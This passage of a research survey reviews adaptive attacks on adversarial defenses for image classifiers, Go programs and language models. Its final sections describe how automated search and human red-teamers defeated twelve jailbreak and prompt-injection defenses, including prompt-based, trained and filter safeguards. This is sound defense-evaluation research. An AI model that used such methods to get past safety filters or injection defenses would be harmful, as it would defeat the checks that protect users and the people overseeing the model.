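ME-Net, which deletes random pixels and rebuilds the image, also has a version trained on adversarial examples. The paper's own tests used BPDA on the whole cleaning step and restarted the attack several times, but computed each gradient from a single random choice of deleted pixels.

Averaging 40 gradients at every step lowered the ordinary version's accuracy under attack from 35% to 15% and the adversarially trained version's from 50% to 32%. With adversarial training alone, the same architecture keeps over 40%, so the cleaning step made it less robust. As with thermometer encoding, the likely cause is a weak training attack, which also used BPDA without averaging.

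The attackers then removed the cleaning step and attacked only the ordinary version's classifier. They couldn't get its accuracy below 10%, although it had never trained on adversarial examples. Training on incomplete, rebuilt images seems to have made it slightly robust, which supports part of the designers' reasoning.

k-WTA did much more damage to adversarial training. Its gradients are valid only over very short distances, so the attackers averaged them over 20,000 random points around each image. This left the adversarially trained version with 0.16%, compared with 18.5% under AutoAttack.

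### Diffusion models as purifiers

Purification became more promising when designers had better image generators. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which cleans an image with a diffusion model before an ordinary classifier labels it. The first step mixes the image with random noise:

x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · n

Here n is noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure goes a tenth of the way from the image to pure noise. With the usual settings, α is then about 0.9, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models normally use pixel values from −1 to 1, where an adversarial change of 8/255 is about 0.06. The noise is therefore around five times as large as the attacker's change.

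The second step runs the diffusion model in reverse. The model estimates the noise in the image, removes a little of it, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise and repeats this until the image is clean. The first step has to add enough noise to remove the adversarial change without erasing the object. Nie and colleagues prove that ordinary and adversarial images become statistically harder to tell apart as the noise increases. The proof covers the two sets of images as a whole, so it doesn't guarantee the right label for any particular image.

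DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier had 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on a sample of 512 test images. The best adversarially trained network of that architecture in the same comparison had 65.24%. DiffPure also didn't require retraining the classifier or choosing in advance which attacks to defend against.

### The cost of a full gradient

Attacking DiffPure directly requires computing a gradient through every denoising step. The usual method, backpropagation, stores the intermediate values of each step, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports memory use of up to 25 GB for five steps on a 256 × 256 image. The attacker also has to repeat the calculation for many random draws at each attack step.

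Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing the steps. This gradient is exact in theory, but errors in the numerical solver can make it wrong.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with what they call a surrogate process. It removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, longer steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker computes gradients on this shortened version and tests the images on the real defense. The table shows DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the same classifier architecture throughout:

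| Attack | How it gets the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Treats purification as returning its input | 81.45% |
| PGD | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, in the designers' test | Adjoint method | 70.64% |
| AutoAttack | Surrogate process | 63.60% |
| PGD | Surrogate process | 46.84% |

Lee and Kim tested DiffPure with PGD, using 200 steps and averaging the gradient over 20 random runs at each step. Changing only the source of PGD's gradient lowered accuracy by 27.5 points. With the surrogate process, AutoAttack left accuracy 17 points higher than PGD did. DiffPure's accuracy fell almost 24 points below the original claim, which refuted the claim, but the defense did not collapse.

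BPDA was the least effective attack because diffusion models change even unaltered images considerably. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) contrasts them with blurring and JPEG compression, which return nearly the same image, so BPDA works much better against those defenses. Other purifiers had based their claims on BPDA and lost more accuracy than DiffPure did. GDMP, which also uses a diffusion model, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%, and DISCO, which rebuilds images with a different kind of network, fell from 47.18% to zero.

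GDMP steers the cleaned image towards the input to preserve the object. One form of this guidance raised accuracy on unaltered images from 87.70% to 93.75% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 38.44% to 6.88%. A cleaned image that stays closer to the input presumably also keeps more of the attacker's change.

### What remains of diffusion purification

In Lee and Kim's tests on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 had 66.01% accuracy under a PGD attack, compared with 46.84% for DiffPure under the same kind of attack. The best adversarially trained networks now reach almost 74% under AutoAttack. Nie and colleagues had reported that the two methods worked better together, but an attack with stronger gradients reversed this result. Putting purification in front of an adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%, and purification with more noise lowered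 it to 52.97%.

Lee and Kim also designed a purifier, which cleans each image eight times with increasing amounts of noise. Its accuracy was 55.82% on CIFAR-10 and 42.15% on ImageNet at 4/255, where the best adversarially trained network they tested reached 39.11%. That lead may not be real, because *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients through an entire diffusion-based defense, apparently the same one, and left it with about 19.9% accuracy. The attack took two days on two A100 graphics processors. It may have allowed changes of up to 8/255, in which case the 42.15% and 19.9% figures aren't directly comparable.

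Much of the remaining robustness seems to come from randomness. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.64% to 39.86% when the denoising steps added no fresh noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes a test in which the attacker knows all the random numbers in advance, and concludes that the defense mostly evades attacks instead of removing adversarial changes. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports 16.8% accuracy in this test. These results suggest that purification does little to an attacker's change when the attacker can predict the noise. They don't refute claims that assume secret randomness, because a real defender can draw new numbers for every image.

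DiffBreak, a 2025 attack by Kassis and colleagues, makes smooth changes across larger areas of the image, which denoising has trouble removing. According to *TARO* (2026), it reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% in a test on 64 CIFAR-10 images. This result lies outside the ℓ∞ threat model because DiffBreak limits how different the image looks instead of how much each pixel changes. Within that model, the lowest accuracy reported here for DiffPure with secret randomness on CIFAR-10 is 46.84%.

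Papers on newer purifiers still report high accuracy under attacks that use approximate gradients. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 69.08% accuracy under its designers' own BPDA attack. DiffPure's accuracy was almost 35 points higher under BPDA than under the surrogate process, so a BPDA result is weak evidence of how such a defense would perform under a better gradient. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) now gives attackers a way to compute exact gradients through long purification loops with limited memory.

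### Ensemble everything everywhere

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tried to make classifiers robust by imitating features of human vision. Their defense makes four copies of a CIFAR image at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, adds random noise, shifts and color changes, and gives them to one network. It then takes separate predictions from many of the network's layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction often doesn't change the predictions from earlier layers.

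A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then does the same for each class across the layers. For each class it returns a middle-ranking score, the third highest in the released code, so that no single layer can decide the result. An attacker's gradient therefore passes through only a few layers at a time, and those layers change as the image changes.

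Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that, without adversarial training, their defense reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. With a little adversarial training, the figures rose to about 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the best models of the time. They also found that attacks on the defense produced recognizable features of the target class, and took this as further support for the defense.

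Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr attacked the defense within months, and a second group, Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, did so independently. Their joint report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, gives results for networks trained with the released code. The attacks build on one another from row to row:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
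| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Gradients from a copy with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax while computing gradients made the largest difference on CIFAR-10, which shows that CrossMax had been masking the gradients. These results come from 100 images per dataset. The attackers couldn't test the larger and adversarially trained models behind the highest robustness claims because the designers had not released them.

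The first version of the report wrongly claimed near-zero accuracy. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced the error to an attack that ran in up to 20 rounds. Each round measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake and corrected their figures. They now save the altered images to disk and check them with a separate program.

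Fort ran his own attack within the correct limit, on a stronger version that used all 54 layers, and reported a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. If that figure is roughly right, his own test refutes the original claim of 48%. He also argued that some successful attacks had changed what the picture showed. At a lecture, he gave the audience two altered images and a short list of labels, and they mostly agreed with the model's wrong answers. Two images and a restricted choice of labels are weak evidence that this happens often.

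### Carlini's explanation for weak evaluations

Carlini says designers' tests stay weak because good tests are difficult, conferences lack qualified reviewers, and designers have little to gain from breaking their own work. He was especially worried that designers now argued at length that their defenses didn't mask gradients when the defenses did mask them.

The error-correcting codes defense had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 0.5. Its designers took the fall in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking. But at that limit an attacker can turn every image the same gray, so the designers could have seen that the reported accuracy was too high without writing a new attack.

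The difficulty of evaluating a defense explains some of the failures well. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive, because its designers seemed to have done everything right. But the designers' own attack had a flawed objective, which was to maximize the highest score among the detectors for wrong labels. It can raise that score by raising all the scores equally, which leaves the predicted label unchanged. DiffPure's designers also made a serious attempt to compute full gradients. Even experienced attackers make mistakes, as the errors in the attacks on SAP and Ensemble everything everywhere show.

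Other failures were easy to find. The original evaluation of the ensemble diversity defense ran PGD for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Against Ensemble everything everywhere, a long run of ordinary PGD did better than AutoAttack. A test from 2022 would also have exposed the problem. It retrains the network's last layer so that every image has an adversarial example nearby, then checks whether the attack from the original evaluation finds it. That attack passed only 60% of the time.

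There is less evidence about reviewers. Carlini estimates that each of the three conferences was receiving 50 to 100 papers on defenses, so some were bound to reach reviewers who had never evaluated a defense. All thirteen defenses and DiffPure had passed review. But the 2020 study covered only accepted papers, so it can't show how many weak evaluations the reviewers caught. Schlarmann, Croce and Hein posted their objections to Ensemble everything everywhere as a public comment on OpenReview, a site where conferences publish submissions and reviews.

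Carlini points out that a designer who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has nothing to publish. Lee and Kim's work partly tests whether this incentive matters, because they attacked other people's purifiers and then evaluated their own. They used the same method for both, so the lower figure in *Keep It Real* may reflect the computation that exact gradients require more than any reluctance to find a flaw. Fort's case fits Carlini's explanation better, because he reported an adaptive attack that cut his own defense's accuracy by more than half only after outsiders had published theirs.

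## Other perturbations, Go programs and language models

PGD training protects a network against the kinds of change that its attack searches. The two networks that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017 have kept nearly all of their measured accuracy within their ℓ∞ limits, but their training covered no other kind of change, and attackers outside a contest don't have to obey those limits. Researchers have tested whether this robustness carries over to other image changes, and have also tried adversarial training on Go programs and language models, where nobody can list every possible attack.

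### The MNIST network beyond its ℓ∞ limit

The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any pixel, the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, and the ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives an ℓ1 size of 235 and an ℓ2 size of 8.4. Turning two black pixels white gives an ℓ1 size of only 2 and an ℓ2 size of 1.4, but it exceeds the challenge's ℓ∞ limit because each pixel changes by 1.

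Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the ℓ∞ limit and attacked the MNIST challenge network without using its weights. They built adversarial examples on three undefended networks with an attack called EAD, which keeps both the ℓ1 and the ℓ2 size of the change small. They used 1,000 test images and compared EAD with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimizes only the ℓ2 size. A confidence setting in EAD and Carlini–Wagner determines how strongly the undefended networks must prefer the wrong label. The untargeted results include these:

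| Attack | Success rate | Average ℓ1 size | Average ℓ2 size | Average ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| Carlini–Wagner, confidence 50 | 99.1% | 78.7 | 5.6 | 0.94 |
| EAD, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| EAD, confidence 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |

None of these results counts against the original claim, because the most altered pixel changed by well over 0.3 on average. PGD's success at 0.8 also shows little, because no classifier can withstand changes of 0.5 or more to every pixel. The EAD result is more informative. At the lower confidence setting, EAD's total change was about an eighth of PGD's, and Sharma and Chen describe the visual distortion as minimal, though they judged this from sample pictures rather than a test with viewers.

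A defender can't solve the problem by training with a larger ℓ∞ limit. When Sharma and Chen retrained the network with ε = 0.4, its accuracy was 11.35% on both unaltered and attacked images. That is the share of ones in the MNIST test set, so the network presumably labeled every image a one.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested the same network in three norms with a wide range of attacks. An image counted as a failure if any of them succeeded:

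| Limit | Ordinary network | Ordinary network with pixels rounded to black or white | PGD-trained network | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 0% | 64% | 88% | 8% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% | 80% |
| ℓ0, 12 pixels | 19% | 38% | 0% | 78% |

The PGD-trained network was less robust than the ordinary one when the attacker could change a few pixels by any amount. Changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half of the images, compared with nine for the ordinary network. Some robustness carried over to the ℓ2 norm, where the PGD-trained network kept 35% accuracy. However, the median size of the smallest successful change was only 1.4, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary network.

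The gradient-based attacks had missed most of this weakness. An ℓ2 version of PGD left the network with 88% accuracy, while the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels, left it with 37%. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trace the masking to the brightness thresholds in the network's first layer. An ℓ2 attacker can push a black pixel over the threshold by concentrating the change on a few pixels, but the gradient does not indicate that this would help.

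ABS, in the last column, is Schott and colleagues' own defense. It trains a separate image generator for each digit, searches for the closest image that each can produce, and picks the digit whose generator best explains the input. Later attacks by other researchers refuted many claims for defenses that use a similar search loop, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of usable gradients may have given ABS an unfair advantage. They designed an attack specifically for ABS and derived a lower bound, averaging 0.69, on the ℓ2 change needed to fool it. The median change that their attacks needed was 2.3, so a better attack might succeed with considerably smaller changes. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, ABS classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly.

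### The cost of training on several kinds of change

Tramèr and Boneh prove that including the other kinds of change in training can't always solve the problem. They use a simple example, much like the linear classifier with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.02 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has the right sign about 98% of the time.

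An ℓ∞ attacker who may change every value by 0.04 can reverse the average of every weak feature but barely affects the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a total change of 2 can reverse the strong feature but barely affects the sum of the weak ones. If an input's strong feature looks positive and its weak ones look negative, it could be a positive example after the ℓ∞ attack or a negative example after the ℓ1 attack. Because these attacks make the two classes look statistically identical, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is the same accuracy as always giving one answer.

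Photographs are much more complicated than this, so the theorem doesn't show how large the conflict is in practice. To measure it, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks in two ways. The "max" strategy attacks each image with every kind of change and trains on the result with the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them. On CIFAR-10 they used an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 and combined it with either an ℓ1 limit of 2000/255 or rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. The table gives union accuracy, which counts an image only if the network withstands both kinds of attack on it:

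| Training | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | ℓ∞ and rotation or shift |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other kind only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, "avg" | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, "max" | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible if there were no conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row is the accuracy of the weaker of two specialized networks, each tested only on the attack it trained against. A single network can match it if training against one kind of change doesn't interfere with the other, and if one specialized network fails on every image that the other fails on. The networks trained on both kinds were about five percentage points less accurate than the weaker specialized network. They reached 100% accuracy on the training images, so a large part of the difficulty was generalizing to new images. More training data might help, as it did for a single norm. The time spent on attacks during training grows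 in proportion to the number of kinds of change.

An attacker can also combine the two kinds. When the attacker used part of the limit to rotate and shift an image and the rest for ℓ∞ changes, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Combining ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes on CIFAR-10 had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Training against each kind separately therefore left the networks more vulnerable to some mixtures.

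When Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on MNIST against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, accuracy was only about 50%, even though separate networks did well against each attack. The combined networks learned the same brightness thresholds as the 2017 network. The thresholds resisted ℓ∞ changes but hid the gradients from the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training, which lowered the training loss without removing the adversarial examples. Single-step training fails in a similar way, but Tramèr and Boneh used strong iterative attacks against the current weights.

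They found a clear sign that the training objective can favor gradient masking. A network trained only on ℓ∞ changes had a lower loss on gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than networks trained directly on those attacks, but the directly trained networks were much more robust against better attacks. Direct training had reached a more robust solution even though its training loss was higher. At least on MNIST, the success of iterative adversarial training can therefore depend partly on which solution it happens to reach.

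### Later methods for several norms

Later work has mainly tried to reduce the computation needed for multi-norm training and the conflict between norms. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020) introduced stochastic adversarial training, which picks one kind of attack at random for each update instead of running them all. Training then takes about as much computation as it does for a single norm, but the network doesn't always train on the worst change available.

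Another shortcut is to fine-tune a network that is already robust in one norm. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, found that one pass of ℓ1 training removed much of an ℓ∞-robust network's ℓ∞ robustness. To prevent this, they train on the worse of two adversarial examples for each image, one from each norm, and penalize differences between the network's outputs for the two. They apply the penalty only to images on which the network still resists ℓ∞ attacks, since it has no ℓ∞ robustness to lose on the others.

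RAMP's union accuracy reached 53.3% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, with limits of 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞. This is lower than Tramèr and Boneh's 61.1%, but the ℓ∞ limit was twice as large and the test included a third norm. A smaller network trained from scratch scored 44.6% under AutoAttack and 81.2% on unaltered images. On ImageNet, the best union accuracy was 29.1%. RAMP's penalty resembles adversarial logit pairing, whose robustness collapsed under longer attacks. However, RAMP keeps the worst-case loss as its main training term, and Jiang and Singh evaluated it with a much stronger set of attacks.

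Proofs can also cover several norms. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) describes a certified method called CURE and reports that its proven union accuracy exceeds that of other multi-norm methods by 20% on MNIST and 8% on CIFAR-10.

All of these methods require the designer to list the kinds of change in advance. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) ranks 16 CIFAR-10 models on a collection of attacks that no model had seen in full during training. It ranks average and worst-case performance separately, since a model can do well on most attacks and still fail on one. Jiang and Singh report a similar test, in which RAMP's union accuracy against unseen attacks was 26.1%. That is about half of RAMP's best figure for the norms it trained on, so its robustness carries over only partly to unfamiliar changes.

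### Adversarial training for Go programs

Go seems to favor a defender because programs play far better than people, an attacker can make only legal moves, and winning against an adversary doesn't inherently conflict with playing well. But an earlier project led by Tony Wang trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary played poorly enough to lose to human amateurs.

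The adversary usually used a cyclic attack. It leads its opponent, the victim, to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. The victim could escape by capturing the group inside the ring first, but it doesn't detect the danger in time. People see the danger easily, and an amateur can defend against the attack almost every time.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses against new adversaries. Each adversary learned by playing many games against a fixed copy of the victim. It could run the victim's network on any position but had no access to its weights or gradients. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search per move is measured in visits. More visits make the victim stronger, so an adversary's win rate is hard to interpret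 without the victim's visit count.

KataGo's developer had already used the first defense. From December 2022, 0.08% of the games that KataGo played against itself in training started from hand-written positions showing the cyclic attack. This share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary.

For the second defense, Tseng and colleagues alternated between attack and defense for nine rounds. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. A new adversary then trained against the improved victim. The third defense replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network builds up information about the board from small neighborhoods, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

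The table shows how new adversaries did against each defense. Each adversary's training compute is a percentage of the victim's total and includes the compute used to train the earlier network from which the adversary started.

| Victim | New adversary's method | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
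| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic attack by the ninth-round adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
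| Nine rounds | Cyclic attack by the ninth-round adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic attack by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, the victim needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a board position. This weakness does not involve rings, so training on the hand-written positions could not have prepared the victim for it. By May 2024 KataGo's training also included positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack, but another cyclic adversary still beat it in most games.

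The vision transformer result rules out convolution as the cause of the weakness. The adversary trained against the transformer needed more compute than its victim because Tseng and colleagues had trained the victim relatively briefly. The original adversary, with no training against the transformer, won 2.5% of its games against it at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that learning only from games against an equal opponent leaves programs with the same weakness, whatever their architecture.

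### Why nine rounds did not close the gap

In each round, the victim soon won over 95% of its games against the adversary it was training with, and it continued to beat the earlier ones. But the next adversary could usually succeed with a slightly different cyclic attack, for example by changing the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player. The victim seems to have learned to recognize particular versions of the attack instead of the general danger to a ring of stones.

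Attacking the victim more often might have forced it to learn the general rule. In PGD training on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images, the attack runs against new weights about 390 times per pass through the data. In the Go experiment, the victim faced a single frozen adversary throughout each of nine rounds. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the victim to resist them, so running many more rounds would have required a great deal of compute. Tseng and colleagues suggest developing attacks that need less compute and training against a much larger and more varied collection of them.

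The iterated training gave some protection. The separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096, where the original adversary had won 97% against the undefended program. However, an adversary trained against the ninth-round victim could still win 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The defense also somewhat weakened the program's ordinary play, as the undefended KataGo network won 66% of its games against the ninth-round victim with equal search.

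The low compute percentages somewhat understate how much compute the attacks used relative to the defense, because most of the ninth-round victim's total went into KataGo's original training, long before the defense began. The victim's total was about 28,300 GPU-days, roughly 6,600 more than the total of about 21,700 for the network it started from. The separately trained adversary used about 1,400 GPU-days, which is 5% of the victim's total but 21% of that difference. The attacker still had the advantage, though a smaller one than the 5% figure suggests.

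### Twelve defenses for language models

Language models face two common kinds of attack through text. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model give harmful answers that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve defenses against jailbreaks, prompt injections or both.

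They had three automated methods. One estimated useful changes from the model's gradients, another trained a second language model by reinforcement learning to write better attacks, and the third repeatedly revised the most promising attack texts. For each defense, they chose the method they thought most likely to work. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to get past some of the defenses. The attack success rates below are from the automated methods:

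| Type | Defense | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | over 95% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | over 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Adds a prompt optimized against known attacks | 96% to 98% |
| Training on attack data | Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 100% |
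| Training on attack data | StruQ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 100% |
| Training on attack data | Meta SecAlign | Trains models that use tools to resist injections | 96% |
| Filter | Protect AI | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | over 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | over 90% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Google's proprietary filter | over 90% |
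| Filter | PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or unsafe | 71% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a hidden test task | bypassed in every case |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Compares the model's actions with those in a second run | 76%; 95% with knowledge of the defense |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The Meta SecAlign paper, for example, reported 2% on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for models that use tools, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96% in the same setting. The rates aren't directly comparable between defenses because the tasks and the attacker's goals differed. Against StruQ, for instance, the attacker only had to make the model produce a fixed phrase.

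The filters have the same weakness as detectors for adversarial images, since an attacker can search for a text that passes the filter and still works on the model behind it. Nasr and colleagues gave their search method the filter's confidence score and decision after each attempt. PIGuard's result suggests that some filters make attacks harder, and Nasr and colleagues concede that filters can block unsophisticated attackers. Many of the successful texts looked harmless, so a stricter filter would also have rejected more legitimate text.

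The results against MELON show how much the attacker's knowledge can matter. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a hidden task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions in both runs. The search method succeeded 76% of the time without a description of this defense and 95% of the time with one. But the contest results suggest that even the automated attacks with good feedback were not the strongest possible. On a selected group of tasks and defenses, the search method succeeded in 69% of cases, while the contest's human participants together succeeded in all of them.

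### Fixed attack data and attacks inside the training loop

The three defenses that trained on attack data, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign, did no better than the prompts and filters. Their designers collected attack texts from rules, templates and optimization procedures and trained on them. Nasr and colleagues compare these defenses with early attempts at adversarial training for images, and write that training on a fixed set of precomputed or weak attacks doesn't generalize. They say only methods that optimize the attack inside the training loop give meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack that the loop searches.

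As with images, a language model can learn to resist every text in a fixed collection and stay vulnerable to others, whereas an attack run during training keeps searching the updated model for weaknesses. KataGo's hand-written positions were a fixed collection in this sense, although people added to it as players found new attacks. The nine rounds were in between, because the adversary changed but stayed frozen for long periods.

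The twelve results don't test this explanation directly. A direct test would train one version of a language model on stored attacks and another on fresh ones, then run the same new attack on both. Data Sentinel also complicates the explanation. Its designers trained it with a minimax objective, in which the detector learns against attacks that adapt to it, and it still failed every time. The attack that worked changed the meaning of the assigned task while keeping the expected form of the answer. If the training attack never searched for such texts, the failure fits the limitation Nasr and colleagues attach to their claim, but it also shows that training against an adaptive attack isn't enough when that attack searches only a small part of what a real attacker can do.

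### Why the search over text is weak

An image attack can follow a gradient because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. Suppose an embedding were a single number, the current token were at 0.50, and the gradient showed that a slightly higher number would raise the loss. A pixel could move to 0.51, but the next higher token might be at 0.90. The loss there could be lower than at 0.50, because the gradient only describes how the loss changes close to 0.50.

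GCG, a standard gradient attack on language models, uses the gradient to select candidate replacement tokens and then runs the model to see which ones help. According to Nasr and colleagues, optimizing a 20-token suffix takes 500 steps with 512 queries each. That is 256,000 queries for one attack, while the inner maximization in PGD training on CIFAR-10 used seven gradient steps. Running the full attack at every training update would be impractical, so designers have to shorten it or reuse earlier attack texts, which weakens the inner maximization.

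Attacks on language models are hard to search for mainly because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, not because there are too many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 suffixes of 20 tokens. A CIFAR-10 ball contains far more images, a number with more than 3,700 digits. PGD still works on images because nearby images usually have similar losses, so it can ignore almost all of the ball.

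Images given to language models don't have this protection. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, used ordinary PGD on public image models to make pictures that commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 misread, without access to the commercial models' weights. In hundreds of attacks meant to make models misidentify people or to evade content filters, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

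The second difficulty is that text attacks have no natural limit like 8/255. An attacker can rewrite the whole message, invent a setting for it, or spread a request over a long conversation. Even a perfect inner maximization over all 20-token suffixes would miss most of the attacker's options, including these, just as perfect ℓ∞ training can leave a network open to large changes in a few pixels.

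The search also needs a reliable measure of success. An attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier can compare the predicted label with the correct one, but judging whether an open-ended answer is harmful often requires a second model. Nasr and colleagues warn that these judges are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. People can't check every attack in a training loop, so the loop may use much of its computation on texts that fool the judge without producing a harmful answer.

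### Language models trained with an attack in the loop

R2D2, a defense introduced with the HarmBench jailbreak benchmark in 2024, comes closer to PGD training. It keeps a pool of attack texts, continually updates them with GCG against the model's current weights, and trains the model to refuse the requests they contain. In its designers' tests, the trained model resisted GCG well but gained less robustness to attacks that work differently. Later that year, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion reported that an attack adapted to R2D2 had a 100% success rate, as judged by another language model. As with the MNIST network, robustness to the attack used in training carried over only partly to other attacks.

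Continuous adversarial training changes the embeddings directly instead of searching over tokens. The attack used in training can then take small gradient steps within a ball, as PGD does with pixels, which requires much less compute. Latent adversarial training does the same with activations deeper inside the network. Tseng and colleagues suggest that this approach could also speed up the search for attacks on Go programs.

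But the ball of allowed changes poorly matches the changes someone can make by typing. Most points inside it don't correspond to any text, so some of the training goes into resisting inputs that no user can produce. Replacing one word can also move an embedding outside the ball, and rewriting a whole message moves many embeddings. Training this way helps against text attacks only if robustness to small internal changes carries over to large changes in wording. R2D2, continuous training and latent training are not among the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked, so those results don't show how well they would withstand similar attackers.

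Larger models may benefit more from adversarial training, but size doesn't remove these problems. In 2024 Howe, McKenzie and colleagues tested language models of different sizes on classification tasks. Adversarial training improved robustness with much less computation than increasing the model's size, and larger models trained this way were more robust to modified attacks. But when both sides used more computation, the attacker gained more than the defender in some settings and about as much in others.

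## Features that predict survival, and break priors by type of defense

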